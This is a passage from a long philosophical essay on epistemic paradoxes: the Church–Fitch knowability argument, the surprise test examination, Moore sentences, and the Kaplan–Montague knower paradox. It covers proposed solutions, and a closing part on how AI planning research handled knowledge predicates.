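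Line 2 requires knowledge to distribute over "and"; line 3 requires factivity. The rest is ordinary logic. The proof does not use the diagonal lemma, since no sentence in it refers to itself. The second half of "p, but you do not know that p" is about p, not about the whole sentence.

Fitch published this argument in 1963, a year before his paper on deducibility. He got it from an anonymous referee's report of 1945, and Joe Salerno later established from archives that the referee was Alonzo Church. The argument is famous as an objection to the view that every truth can be known. Suppose that view is right and some truth p is unknown. Then "p, and nobody knows that p" is also a truth, so somebody could know it, but the five lines show that nobody could. Anyone who holds that all truths are knowable must therefore accept that people already know all of them. Timothy Williamson considers this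 "an embarrassment, not a paradox" for the theories it affects.

Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, tries to rescue those theories by denying that people who can grasp two propositions can always grasp their conjunction. The principle that every truth is knowable might then not apply to "p, and nobody knows that p". This doesn't change the five lines, so it doesn't affect the surprise test.

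Fan also notes that the argument works for any operator that is factive and distributes over "and", and that variants can do without one or the other. Belief, for example, is not factive, but a person still cannot believe a Moore sentence about himself if his beliefs are consistent and, whenever he believes something, he also believes that he believes it. If he believed p, he would believe that he believed it, so he could not consistently believe that he did not. Consistency alone is not enough. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada, 2026) shows this with a model of two possible situations, in one of which a person believes p and also wrongly believes that he does not believe it.

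### A week of two days

In a longer week, the announcement becomes a series of Moore sentences joined by "or". Either the test is on Monday and you will not know it beforehand, or it is on Wednesday and you will not know it beforehand, and so on. People can know such a statement even when they could not know any of its parts. For example, you can reasonably believe that either the number of stars is even and you do not believe it is even, or the number is odd and you do not believe it is odd. The five-line proof therefore does not settle this case, in which the students' knowledge also changes from one evening to the next.

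Chow takes a derivation for two days from a 1984 paper by Roy Sorensen. Let Q₁ and Q₂ mean, as before, that the test is on day one or day two. Let K₁ mean "on the evening before day one the students know that", let K₂ mean the same for the evening before day two, and write ∨ for "or". The announcement is E:

(Q₁ ∨ Q₂) ∧ (Q₁ → ¬K₁Q₁) ∧ (Q₂ → (¬K₂Q₂ ∧ K₂¬Q₁))

According to E, there will be a test. If it is on day one, the students will not know this the evening before. If it is on day two, they will know the evening before that day one has passed without a test, but not that the test is on day two. Unlike Fitch's S, E does not contain a name for itself. The derivation needs four assumptions.

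- Distribution: whoever knows A ∧ B knows A and knows B, and whoever knows both A → B and A knows B.
- Knowledge of logic: the students know every logical truth, and these principles about knowledge count as logic.
- Factivity: nobody knows anything false.
- Retention: the students know on the first evening that they will know E on the second, which is K₁K₂E.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. K₂E → ¬Q₂. Suppose the students know E on the second evening and the test is on day two. E is true, by factivity, so they know that there was no test on day one and do not know that it is on day two. But they know from E that it is on one of the two days, so by distribution they do know that it is on day two. That is a contradiction.
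2. K₁(K₂E → ¬Q₂). Line 1 follows from the principles about knowledge alone, so the students know it on the first evening.
3. K₁¬Q₂, from line 2 and retention, by distribution.
4. K₁E. The students know that K₂E implies E, by factivity, and retention gives them K₂E.
5. K₁Q₁. They know from E that the test is on one of the two days, and by line 3 they know that it is not on day two.
6. ¬K₁Q₁. By factivity, lines 4 and 5 make both E and Q₁ true, and together these imply that the students do not know Q₁.

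Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the four assumptions cannot all be true. This is a weaker result than Fitch's derivation, which refuted the announcement itself. E is still consistent, and it comes true if, for example, the students distrust the teacher throughout and she gives the test on either day. With five days, retention becomes a longer chain, in which the students know on Sunday that they will know on Monday that they will know on Tuesday, and so on.

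Chow stops at showing the students that their assumptions conflict. Most work on knowledge and the surprise test also tries to identify which assumption to give up. Retention, the natural candidate, implies both that the students know E now and that they will still know it later. Quine denied that they know it now.

### Binkley's ideal student

Quine later recommended giving up the concept of knowledge and speaking only of true beliefs held more or less firmly. This would not remove the puzzle, which can also be stated in terms of belief, as Robert Binkley showed in 1968. He considered a student who is perfectly consistent, believes everything that follows from his beliefs, never forgets, and is aware of all this. According to Binkley, such a student expects to keep every belief he now has.

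Suppose it is Thursday evening in a week with classes on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and there has been no test. The announcement and the two days without a test together imply "the test is on Friday, but you do not believe it". The student cannot believe this Moore sentence, so he has to give up one of the premises. He is surer of his memory than of the teacher's word, so he stops believing the announcement. On Sunday he can already foresee that this might happen. But if he believed the announcement on Sunday, he would expect to still believe it on Thursday, whatever happened in between. Binkley concludes that he does not believe it on Sunday either.

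The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the description of Thursday compelling but rejects the step back to Sunday. The student's difficulty arises only if the teacher waits until Friday, and on Sunday he has no reason to think she will. It often makes sense to defer to the opinions one will hold later, when one will know more, but not to opinions one would hold in circumstances that may never arise. A driver would stop trusting his fuel gauge if the car ran out of fuel with the needle at half, but he does not have to distrust it now. Binkley's conclusion, like Quine's, also conflicts with the fact that the students seem to learn something from the announcement.

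Binkley's student must also know that he will not forget, as this example shows. Your anesthesiology professor announces a test on either Wednesday or Friday. If it is on Wednesday, she will give you a drug five minutes after class that replaces your memory of the test with a false memory of an ordinary lesson. Wednesday's class ends without a test, so you then know that the test is on Friday. Ten minutes later you no longer know it. Nobody has drugged you and your memory is accurate, but you would have the same memory if there had been a test. Binkley can deal with the example by adding one more stipulation about his student. The example matters more because it shows that you can lose knowledge without forgetting anything or meeting any evidence against what you knew.

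### Losing knowledge without forgetting

Sorensen's *Blindspots* (1988) accepts Binkley's account of Thursday but not his account of Sunday. A blindspot is a consistent proposition that a particular person cannot know or rationally believe at a particular time. On Sunday the announcement is not a blindspot for the students, and they know it is true on the teacher's authority. If there has been no test by Thursday evening, the announcement implies that the test is on Friday and that the students do not know this, which is a blindspot for them. They therefore no longer know that the announcement is true, although they still remember it. Since they no longer know that there will be a test on Friday, a Friday test surprises them and the announcement comes true.

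Unlike the students, the teacher's colleagues can infer on Thursday from the same facts that the test is on Friday, because "surprise" meant a surprise to the students. So people who reason perfectly from the same information can still disagree.

In the two-day derivation, Sorensen's students satisfy K₁E but not K₁K₂E. On the first evening they know that the announcement is true, but they cannot rule out that day one will pass without a test and that they will then no longer know it.

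Gilbert Harman described a similar loss of knowledge in 1973, in response to a puzzle of Kripke's. If I know that my car is in the parking lot, I also know that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, so it seems that I may ignore it. Then a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like mine being towed away. Harman answered that once I hear the report, I may no longer know where my car is, so I can no longer dismiss the report as misleading. In the same way, two days without a test can undermine what the students knew on Sunday.

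The parallel is not exact, because Doug's report is evidence that my car has gone, whereas by Thursday the teacher has done nothing to suggest that she is unreliable. Sorensen accepts that the students must doubt her anyway. The amnesia example is closer, because there too the knowledge disappears without any evidence against it.

Wright and Sudbury proposed a solution of this kind in 1977, and Marcoci reports an objection that Charles Chihara made to it in 1985. If the teacher also guarantees that the students will never lose their knowledge of the announcement, then they apparently know that they will keep it, and retention holds again. But the derivation suggests that the students cannot know this guarantee, because if they did they would satisfy K₁K₂E, which leads to a contradiction. The guarantee can still be true, for example if the test is on day one and they know E afterwards, so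 it is another truth that the students cannot know, as in the one-day week. Quine's verdict is right for this announcement, and it hardly conflicts with common sense to deny that students can know so elaborate a promise.

### Five students in a line

Other authors have blamed the students' assumption that they will remember the announcement, or the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Both seem necessary for retention. But Sorensen devised a version of the puzzle that requires neither, and Chow calls it brilliant.

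Five students, Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, stand in a line. Each can see the backs of those who come before him in the alphabet, so Eric sees four backs and Art sees none. The teacher shows them four silver stars and one gold star and puts one on each student's back. She announces that the student with the gold star must take a test, and that he will not know he has it until they break formation. The students object that it cannot be Eric, since he would see four silver stars and know that the gold one was his. It cannot be Don either, since he knows it is not Eric and would see three silver stars. They rule out everyone else in the same way.

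We can reuse the two-day derivation for a line with only Art and Bob by reading K₁ as "Art knows" and K₂ as "Bob knows". Retention then means that Art knows that Bob knows the announcement, which seems plausible because they both heard it. This assumption does not involve memory or knowledge of one's own knowledge, yet the contradiction still follows, so rejecting principles about either cannot solve this version. The two arguments are so similar that they probably fail for related reasons.

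Blindspots explain the new version. Suppose Bob sees a silver star on Art's back. For Bob, the announcement then implies "you have the gold star and you do not know it", which he cannot know. Art cannot see his own star, so for all he knows, it is silver and Bob is in this position. Art therefore does not know that Bob knows the announcement, even though they both heard it. Nobody has to lose knowledge over time. In the classroom, by contrast, the same students occupy the different positions one after another, so the blindspot appears as a loss of knowledge on Thursday.

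### How an announcement can make itself false

Dynamic epistemic logic is the study of how knowledge changes when people receive information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* discusses Moore sentences, the Church–Fitch argument and the surprise test among the logic's applications to philosophy. In the simplest version, as for Dietzfelbinger, the students' knowledge is a list of open possibilities, and they know whatever is true in all of them. When somebody they trust completely makes an announcement, they cross off every possibility in which the announcement was false when it was made.

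After most announcements, the students know that what they heard is true, but Moore sentences are an exception. Suppose the students' list has two possibilities, a test tomorrow and no test tomorrow, and the teacher truthfully says, "There will be a test tomorrow, and you do not know it." The students cross off "no test". They now know that there will be a test, which makes the sentence false. They still know that it *was* true when she said it, just as Moore could say that he had gone to the pictures but had not believed it at the time.

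Jelle Gerbrandy applied this to the surprise test in 2007. Suppose the students have classes on Monday, Wednesday and Friday and already know that there will be a test. Each evening before a class, they cross off the days that have passed.

| Times the teacher has made the announcement | Days the students cannot rule out | Days on which a test would surprise them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mon, Wed, Fri | Mon, Wed |
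| 1 | Mon, Wed | Mon |
| 2 | Mon | none |

Given what the students know before the teacher's announcement, a Friday test would not surprise them, so the announcement rules out Friday. If the test is on Wednesday, the announcement is true when she makes it. It becomes false on Tuesday evening, because the students have by then excluded Monday and Friday and know that the test is the next day. If she repeats the announcement before the week starts and it is still true, the students can also exclude Wednesday. They then know that the test is on Monday, so she cannot truthfully make the announcement a third time.

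According to Gerbrandy, the students' mistake is to assume that the announcement remains true after the teacher has made it. They are right to exclude Friday, but to exclude Wednesday they use the announcement again, as if she had repeated it. Each repetition corresponds to moving down one row in the table of A₀ to A₅, so the students' mistake here is the same under both approaches.

Unlike Quine's students, Gerbrandy's learn something from the announcement. But they never come to know the announcement itself, even on Sunday, and on this point Gerbrandy and Sorensen differ. In Gerbrandy's logic, students never restore a possibility they have ruled out, so they cannot lose knowledge about the test. They will know on Tuesday that the test is on Wednesday exactly if they know on Sunday that it is on Monday or Wednesday. The model thus has retention built in, and the students can never know the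 announcement, as the two-day derivation would suggest.

Yamada proves that this connection is general. The theorem is about a single person who knows only truths, knows what he knows, and knows what he does not know. For any statement φ about the world and this person's knowledge, the following conditions are equivalent:

- He cannot know φ in any situation.
- φ is equivalent to "φ, and he does not know that φ".
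- Every true announcement of φ removes at least one possibility from his list.
- If somebody keeps announcing φ, it eventually becomes false.

Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard had already proved most of this. Yamada adds the link with the second condition, which makes every unknowable statement a Moore sentence about itself. To see the reason for the last two conditions, suppose that φ is true but he cannot know it. Then his list must contain a possibility in which φ is false, since otherwise he would know φ, and the announcement removes that possibility. Because φ mentions only finitely many basic facts, there are only finitely many kinds of possibility to remove, so φ must eventually become false if the announcement is repeated. Conversely, if he can know φ, then in a situation where he knows it, an announcement removes nothing, and φ stays true however often he hears it.

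One of Marcoci's two main complaints about Gerbrandy's solution is that it merely reproduces the contradiction in a one-day week. If the students' list contains only a Monday test, the announcement is false and removes everything from the list. But students with such a list already know that there will be a test tomorrow, so it is false to tell them that they do not know it. If "no test" is also on the list, the announcement is true and then becomes false in the way described above.

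The other complaint is more serious. Most people take the teacher to mean that the test will be a surprise even after she has announced it. In the three-day week, Gerbrandy's account allows such a test only on Monday, and he dismisses the stronger reading as a genuine paradox of self-reference. But the original story seems to be about the stronger reading, and a Wednesday test in that story surprises all the students. Gerbrandy would have to say that they are surprised only because they reasoned badly.

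Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets accept the stronger reading and let the students decide how far to trust the teacher. They consider degrees of trust from treating her as infallible to barely believing her, and find that each contradicts the students' certainty that there will be a test. The students can stay consistent only by concluding that the announcement is false. They then expect the test every evening until it comes, so even a Monday test does not surprise them. Marcoci objects that nothing in the story suggests that the teacher is lying, and that a teacher who could have surprised her class would have no reason to make an announcement that prevents the surprise.

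### Knowledge compared with deducibility

Four of Wright and Sudbury's conditions for a solution make a useful test. The announcement should be consistent, the teacher should be able to fulfil it after making it, the students should learn something from it, and the solution should explain why it matters that she tells them. Fitch's announcement is inconsistent, Quine's and Binkley's students do not learn from the announcement, and Gerbrandy's teacher has few days left on which to fulfil the stronger promise. Sorensen's solution meets all four conditions. It also explains why there is no paradox when the teacher keeps her plan to herself or tells only her colleagues, which the purely logical approach could explain only by changing what the announcement means. Its drawback is that the students can lose knowledge without any evidence against what they knew, but the amnesia example gives independent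 reason to think that this happens.

The account in terms of deducibility shows exactly which announcement would make the students' reasoning valid. It also doesn't have to assume that the students know every logical truth, or settle whether knowledge can disappear. Chow accepts both approaches, which is fair if the aim is to find a fault in the students' argument. But the story is also about people who hear an announcement, believe it and are then surprised, and the account in terms of knowledge is better for that part.

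If the week has only one day, Fitch's version of the announcement contradicts itself, but the Moore sentence can be true, because students cannot gain knowledge from a premise they do not know.

This also makes it harder to blame self-reference, as Shaw did. E does not need the words "this announcement", because K₂ covers everything the students know on the second evening, including anything they have learned from E. By Yamada's theorem, the announcement in Gerbrandy's model is equivalent to "this announcement is true and you do not know it", which looks self-referential. The equivalence follows from the fact that the students cannot know the announcement, and the announcement can be constructed without the diagonal lemma. The lemma can be applied to knowledge only when knowledge is a predicate of the names of sentences, rather than an operator placed before a sentence.

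## A sentence that says it is known to be false

Sorensen and Gerbrandy treat knowledge as an operator in their accounts of the surprise test. In *A Paradox Regained* (1960), David Kaplan and Richard Montague had instead made it a predicate, K(⌜A⌝), which applies to the name of a sentence, as provability does in arithmetic. This allowed them to write an announcement that refers to itself.

They also gave the announcement a clause that Fitch's version lacks. For a week of one day, Ghari gives it in roughly this form: either you know that this announcement is false, or there will be a test tomorrow and you cannot know that from this announcement. If Q means that there is a test tomorrow, the announcement is a sentence D with

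D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝) ∨ (Q ∧ ¬K(⌜D → Q⌝))

Without the clause K(⌜¬D⌝), the students would refute D much as they refute Fitch's announcement, and D would simply be false. With the clause, they would make D true by coming to know that it is false. Suppose that the students know only truths and know whatever they have proved.

1. D → ¬K(⌜¬D⌝). If the students knew that D was false, it would be false.
2. D → Q. By line 1, if D holds, its second half must hold, and that half includes Q.
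3. K(⌜D → Q⌝). The students have just proved line 2.
4. ¬D. If D held, its second half would hold, but line 3 contradicts that half.
5. K(⌜¬D⌝). The students have just proved line 4.
6. D, because line 5 is its first half.

The test plays almost no part in this argument, so Kaplan and Montague reduced the number of days to zero. With no day left for a test, the announcement becomes "you know that this announcement is false". They called this the paradox of the knower. Thomas Bradwardine had discussed a similar sentence in the fourteenth century.

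### The theorem

Suppose the sentence "we know that this sentence is false" is true. Then we know that it is false, so it is false. This contradicts the supposition, so the sentence is false. But we have just proved this, so we know that the sentence is false, which is what it states. It is therefore also true.

This informal argument assumes that we know whatever we have proved. The theorem of 1960 needs much less, as de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, show in their reconstruction. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S with

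S ↔ K(⌜¬S⌝)

Let K refer to what one particular person knows, and let I(⌜A⌝, ⌜B⌝) be the arithmetical formula for "B is derivable from A". The argument has three premises.

- F: K(⌜¬S⌝) → ¬S. If she knows that S is false, it is false. This is one instance of factivity.
- KF: K(⌜F⌝). She knows F.
- C: (I(⌜F⌝, ⌜¬S⌝) ∧ K(⌜F⌝)) → K(⌜¬S⌝). If ¬S is derivable from F, and she knows F, then she knows ¬S. This is one instance of closure.

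The contradiction takes six lines.

1. S → K(⌜¬S⌝). This is half of the equivalence.
2. S → ¬S, from line 1 and F.
3. ¬S, because S implies its own negation.
4. I(⌜F⌝, ⌜¬S⌝). Lines 1 to 3 derive ¬S from F, and arithmetic can verify a derivation by calculation.
5. K(⌜¬S⌝), from line 4, KF and C.
6. S, from line 5 by the other half of the equivalence.

Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other, so no consistent theory contains arithmetic and all three premises. Very little arithmetic is needed, and a system without mathematical induction is enough.

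C only requires a knower to follow a three-line proof from something she knows, so the theorem does not depend on anyone knowing everything that follows from what she knows. Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, adds that the limits of actual people do not matter. If an ideal knower would satisfy the premises, the theorem shows that there cannot be one.

The derivation also does not depend on what K means. Grim therefore reads K in turn as "somebody could in principle know", "an omniscient God knows" and "it is true", and gets a contradiction each time. He concludes that there is no coherent notion of omniscience, or of all truth. One can accept the theorem without accepting this conclusion. The theorem rules out only a single predicate of sentences that satisfies all three principles in a language that can express arithmetic, so one might instead reject the principles or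 the demand for a single predicate.

### "Nobody knows this sentence"

Many later authors prefer a variant, a sentence N with

N ↔ ¬K(⌜N⌝)

If somebody knew N, N would be true, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows N. Since that is what N states, N is true, and anyone who has followed this argument apparently knows it.

The two versions are almost the same. Negating both sides of the equivalence for S gives ¬S ↔ ¬K(⌜¬S⌝), so ¬S is equivalent to the claim that nobody knows ¬S. A proof that S is false is therefore a proof of a sentence of the same type as N.

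N also has the form of the Gödel sentence, with knowledge in place of provability. The argument for the Gödel sentence is not a proof in the theory that the sentence is about, but it is harder to deny that the argument for N produces knowledge. Students can establish N just by thinking about it, which they cannot do with the Moore sentence "there will be a test tomorrow, and you do not know it".

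Gaifman (1992) gives a version about one person's knowledge. Line 1 reads, "What is written on line 1 is not known by Jill to be true." Jack can work out that Jill does not know it, and that it is therefore true. He is in the same position as the teacher's colleagues in Sorensen's account. But Jill can also follow Jack's argument and check every step. If she still does not know the conclusion, we need to explain how a competent person can understand a short, valid proof without knowing what it proves.

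### Montague's argument about necessity

In 1963 Montague generalised the result by replacing KF and C with one rule, necessitation: if the theory proves A, it also proves K(⌜A⌝). He showed that a theory is inconsistent if it contains arithmetic, this rule and factivity for every sentence. The proof is the argument about N. Factivity gives ¬K(⌜N⌝), which is equivalent to N. The theory therefore proves N, so by necessitation it also proves K(⌜N⌝), which contradicts ¬K(⌜N⌝).

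Necessity also seems to obey both principles. Whatever is necessary is true, and whatever we can prove by logic and arithmetic is necessary. The sentence "this sentence is not necessary" therefore leads to the same contradiction. As Ghari points out, a truth predicate that satisfied schema T would obey both principles too, which makes Tarski's theorem a special case.

Even belief, which is not factive, has a version of the paradox. Suppose somebody believes everything the theory proves and accepts the simple consequences of her beliefs. When she believes something, she also believes that she believes it, and she never believes both a sentence and its negation. Let M be equivalent to "she does not believe M". If she believed M, she would believe that she believed it. But she also believes the equivalence, so she would believe that she did not believe M, and her beliefs would be contradictory.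 She therefore does not believe M. M is equivalent to this conclusion, so the theory has proved M, and she believes it after all. Consistency and awareness of one's own beliefs also made it impossible to believe a Moore sentence about oneself. Here they lead to a contradiction because M, unlike an ordinary Moore sentence, can be proved.

Quine had argued that necessity, if we need it at all, should be a predicate of sentences. Montague replied that then "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed". Modal logic is safe if necessity is an operator. Halbach and Rossi (2024), in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, explain the difference with the sentence "it is necessary that water is H₂O". We can divide it into "it is necessary that" and "water is H₂O". The first part is then an operator, like the adverb "necessarily". Or we can divide it into "it is necessary" and "that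 water is H₂O". The second part is then a name, and "is necessary" is a predicate of the thing named. An operator cannot be applied to a code number, so the diagonal lemma does not apply to it, and nobody can construct S or N in ordinary modal logic.

### What operators cannot express

We often talk about things people know without stating them, as in "Somebody knows everything she told me." An operator has to stand in front of a sentence, and "everything she told me" is not a sentence. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, gives the example "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too." We could start listing instances, such as "if Sally knows that it is raining, then John knows that it is raining," but no finite list is enough, because Sally can always learn something new.

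Philosophers often make such generalisations. Halbach and Rossi mention "There are synthetic truths a priori", which an operator cannot express without extra devices. A predicate also lets us state in one sentence that a person who knows a conditional and its first half knows its second half. Rosenblatt (2014) points out in *The Knowability Argument and the Syntactic Type-Theoretic Approach* that an operator needs a schema with infinitely many instances to do this. Even the textbook definition of knowledge, which begins "S knows that P if and only if P is true", mixes the two forms. The first P stands for a sentence, but the second must stand for the name of one, because "snow is white is true" is not grammatical English.

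Logicians can restore the missing generality by adding variables for propositions, so that the operator language can express "for every p, if she told me that p, then somebody knows that p". In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim shows that such an addition can bring the paradox back. His system gives every formula a code sentence as well as a code number. For example, a trivial truth of arithmetic might be the code for a long formula about knowledge. Because these codes are sentences, an operator can go in front of them. Grim proves a diagonal lemma for this coding and uses it to build a knower sentence with an operator.

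One could object that Grim's operator is really a predicate. When it is applied to a coding sentence, it is about the formula that the sentence encodes, so the sentence serves as a name. Grim sees some merit in this, but replies that the distinction between operators and predicates can then no longer be a matter of grammar. Ghari gives a more direct example that needs no codes. It starts with an ordinary modal logic in which □A implies A, and adds axioms that provide self-referential sentences, including one equivalent to "not □ of this very sentence". Montague's proof then works for the operator, and the logic is inconsistent.

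Conversely, a predicate can be safe. In 1978 Brian Skyrms built a series of languages, each of which can express provability for sentences of the languages below it. His predicate applies to quotation names, which he keeps separate from arithmetical codes, so the diagonal lemma does not produce a sentence about itself. Paul Égré later combined these results, and de Vos and colleagues follow him. The table shows the four cases, assuming that K obeys both factivity and necessitation.

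| | No self-reference involving K | Self-reference involving K |
|---|---|---|
| K is an operator | consistent: ordinary modal logic | inconsistent: modal logic with self-referential axioms |
| K is a predicate | consistent: Skyrms's languages | inconsistent: Montague's theorem |

The results differ between the two columns but not between the two rows, so self-reference matters more in the knower paradox than the choice between operators and predicates. In the surprise test, by contrast, A₅ was contradictory without any self-reference. But self-reference alone does not guarantee a contradiction. Without factivity, Ghari's self-referential modal logic can be consistent, and one version proves the same ordinary modal formulas as the standard logic of provability.

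### Knowledge in levels

Skyrms avoids the paradox by giving up self-reference. De Vos and colleagues object that this also removes harmless sentences, such as a Gödel sentence for Skyrms's own provability predicate. They also find no reason in Skyrms's work for excluding knower sentences from a theory of knowledge, apart from the trouble those sentences cause.

In 1983, C. Anthony Anderson proposed a hierarchy that keeps self-referential sentences. It replaces K with a series of factive predicates K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. A person knows₀ what a basic theory of arithmetic proves. She knows₁ what follows when we add the principle that everything known₀ is true, and each further level adds the same principle for the level before it. She therefore knows that a level is factive only at the next level up.

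The original derivation then stops at line 5. Let S₀ be equivalent to K₀(⌜¬S₀⌝). Factivity still implies that S₀ is false. She knows₁, but does not know₀, that K₀ is factive, so she knows₁ that S₀ is false. S₀ would be true only if she knew₀ that it was false, so there is no contradiction.

De Vos and colleagues judge such proposals by three criteria from Susan Haack. A solution should provide a consistent theory, explain what is wrong with the rejected premise other than that it leads to a paradox, and have the right scope. They rate Anderson's solution highest of the three they examine, but they admit that it still lacks an independent reason for having more than one level. They suggest that the levels are like a series of theories in which each adds that the previous one is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that each theory proves something that the previous one,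 if consistent, cannot.

A drawback of Anderson's theory is that it puts a subscript on "know", which has none in English. Explaining the theory also requires talking about all the levels together, which suggests the sentence "nobody knows this sentence at any level". If somebody knew it at some level, it would be true, so nobody would know it at any level, which is a contradiction. This seems to prove the sentence, so there should be a level at which we know it. To avoid this, Anderson has to keep "knows at some level" out of his hierarchy, just as Kripke had to keep "undefined" out of his language.

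Alexander Paseau has tried to justify the levels independently. He separates them by how a person came to know something. In an example that Rosenblatt quotes, you know₁ that either Giggs or Ronaldo scored the winning penalty in the 2008 Champions League final, and that Ronaldo missed his. If I use what you know₁ to infer that Giggs scored it, I know₂ that he did. So somebody could know a statement at one level without knowing it at a lower one.

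Volker Halbach found a paradox in 2008 that levels of knowledge do not prevent. Let A be equivalent to "it is necessary that nobody knows A", and assume that every truth could be known. If A is true, then somebody could know it, which contradicts A. So A is false. Since nobody can know a falsehood, nobody knows A. We have proved this, so it is necessary, which makes A true.

Separate levels for knowledge and necessity do not prevent the paradox, because the rules for levels apply only to the predicates that a sentence uses, not to those inside quoted names. A uses only "necessary", and "nobody knows A" uses only "knows". A solution with levels would have to put both notions into a common hierarchy, which Rosenblatt finds messy. Anybody who rejects the assumption that every truth could be known, perhaps because of the Church–Fitch argument, can avoid the paradox more easily.

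In 1984 Tyler Burge proposed keeping the single word "know" but letting its level depend on context, much as the place "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is. Suppose that the word "known" on line 1 has level 0. When Jill works out that she does not know₀ what is written there, she comes to know₁ it. If she then says, "I know what is written on line 1", her "know" has level 1, so her statement is compatible with the line. This fits our readiness to say first that Jill cannot know the sentence and then that she does. But nobody seems to notice a shift in the level of "know", although people do notice when "here" changes its reference. Using a single word also does not restore full generality, because in any one context "nobody knows a falsehood" covers only one level.

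Another suggestion is that we know propositions, not sentences, so K(⌜S⌝) does not make sense. Grim (1988) replies by defining a new predicate of sentences, "expresses a proposition that she knows". This predicate seems to satisfy the same three principles, so the derivation applies to it too. A defender of propositions can prevent this by dividing "expresses" into levels as well, but then appealing to propositions does not avoid the need for a hierarchy.

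### Giving up closure

If the three premises cannot all be true, someone who wants a single knowledge predicate and ordinary logic has to reject one of them. Almost nobody rejects factivity. Stephen Maitzen argued in 1998 that closure should be rejected.

Many philosophers already doubt closure, usually because small risks add up. A person may have good reason to believe each of a thousand statements but no good reason to believe that all of them are true. Jerzak points out that this doubt does not apply to the knower paradox, which needs closure only for derivations from a single premise. If F implies ¬S, then ¬S is at least as likely to be true as F. Anyone who rejects premise C must therefore say that a person can know F, follow three lines of logic and not know the conclusion.

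Charles Cross replied in 2001 that the paradox returns even without closure. He defined a broader predicate, K⁺, which holds of every sentence that can be derived from something the person knows, even if she does not know the derived sentence or has never thought of it. K⁺ satisfies closure by definition, because anything derivable from such a sentence is also derivable from what she knows.

Now let S⁺ be equivalent to K⁺(⌜¬S⁺⌝). K⁺ is factive, because what she knows is true and valid derivations preserve truth. We can repeat the six lines for K⁺ with only one more premise, that this instance of factivity follows from something she knows. Cross concludes that the faulty premise is KF, not closure.

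This seems a strong reply, because the remaining premise requires her to know little more than that valid reasoning preserves truth. Gabriel Uzquiano nevertheless argued in 2004 that closure might be at fault. Giving up KF is also hard to accept, because a philosopher who teaches that knowledge implies truth seems to know that principle, but she would have to be unable to know what it implies about S.

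### Knowledge as provability

Suppose that K(⌜A⌝) means that a fixed theory T proves A. In this case we do have to give up KF. If T is sound, F is true, but T cannot prove it, because by lines 1 to 3 a proof of F would yield a proof of ¬S, and T could then also prove S. More generally, by Löb's theorem, T proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it proves A. S is equivalent to the statement that T is inconsistent, so if T is consistent, S is false but T cannot prove ¬S.

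Robert Solovay's 1976 work contains a modal logic that fits this reading. It includes every instance of □A → A but does not allow necessitation, so one cannot infer that any of these instances is provable. Égré recommended this logic as a solution to the knower paradox and compared the knower to an ideal mathematician who generates the theorems of T and reflects on the scope of her knowledge.

De Vos and colleagues reply that what holds for provability need not hold for knowledge. This objection is reasonable, although they accept a similar argument from provability as support for Anderson's hierarchy. The difference matters here because someone who understands why T is sound knows that S is false, though T cannot prove it. Counting only the theorems of T as knowledge leaves out the insight that made the sentence paradoxical.

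### Changing the logic

Jerzak keeps factivity, KF and closure but gives up classical logic. He starts from Kripke's theory of truth, in which the liar is undefined, and treats N in the same way. The classical argument supposes that somebody knows N, derives a contradiction and concludes that nobody does. But if "somebody knows N" is undefined, the contradiction does not show that nobody knows N, which blocks the paradox.

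However, proof by contradiction is then no longer valid in general. If we read "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", even "if A, then A" is undefined when A is undefined. Jerzak therefore adds another kind of conditional, developed by Hartry Field. He finds the resulting theory plausible for everyday talk about knowledge. For mathematical knowledge, he thinks its plausibility depends on an unsettled question about which mathematical truths we could in principle prove.

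### Programs that reason about knowledge

Researchers in artificial intelligence encountered these problems in the 1980s, when they wanted programs to plan with incomplete information. A robot that has to open a safe might plan to ask Mary for the combination. To judge whether the plan will work, it must reason about what Mary knows. An operator is enough for a single fact, but the robot might also need information such as "Mary knows everything in the manual" or "Bill knows something about this safe that I don't". A predicate of sentences can express these easily, but if the robot's axioms also include arithmetic, factivity and necessitation, they are inconsistent. A program that uses classical logic can then prove from them that any plan will succeed.

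Leora Morgenstern wanted a theory in which an agent could start with a sketchy plan and fill in the details as it learned more. In *A First Order Theory of Planning, Knowledge, and Action* (1986), she used a predicate of sentences for its expressive power and proposed a solution to the knower paradox based on Kripke's theory of truth. The drawback, as with Jerzak's later theory, is that some classical inferences are no longer available.

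At the same conference, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque defended predicates within classical logic. Montague's proof applies factivity to N, but N does not correspond to any sentence in an operator language. Des Rivières and Levesque translated the operator language into a language with a knowledge predicate and restricted factivity and the other principles to the translated sentences. N is still in the predicate language, but the principles do not apply to it, so the theory stays consistent. Grim says such predicates avoid the contradiction because they behave enough like operators.

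The restriction also affects harmless sentences. "Mary knows everything in the manual" is not a translation from the operator language either, so the restricted principle of factivity does not cover it. If the robot knows that Bill knows this about Mary, it should be able to infer that Mary does know everything in the manual, but it cannot do so without a further axiom.

The problem also arises when agents exchange information, because a message can be about what its hearer will know after receiving it. In *Knowledge and Communication* (2005), Ernest Davis developed a theory in which agents can tell each other about events, other messages, and what anybody knows now or will know later. He proved that the theory is consistent, but warned that extending it might introduce paradoxes. One of his test cases was the surprise hanging. Suppose that agents pass on only what they know, that hearers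 come to know what they are told and never forget it, and that everybody knows all this. If a judge told a prisoner that he would be hanged on one of two days and would not know beforehand which, the prisoner would satisfy K₁K₂E, which the two-day derivation rules out. Under these assumptions the judge cannot send the announcement, so it does not make the theory inconsistent.

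## Predictions that their subject can defeat

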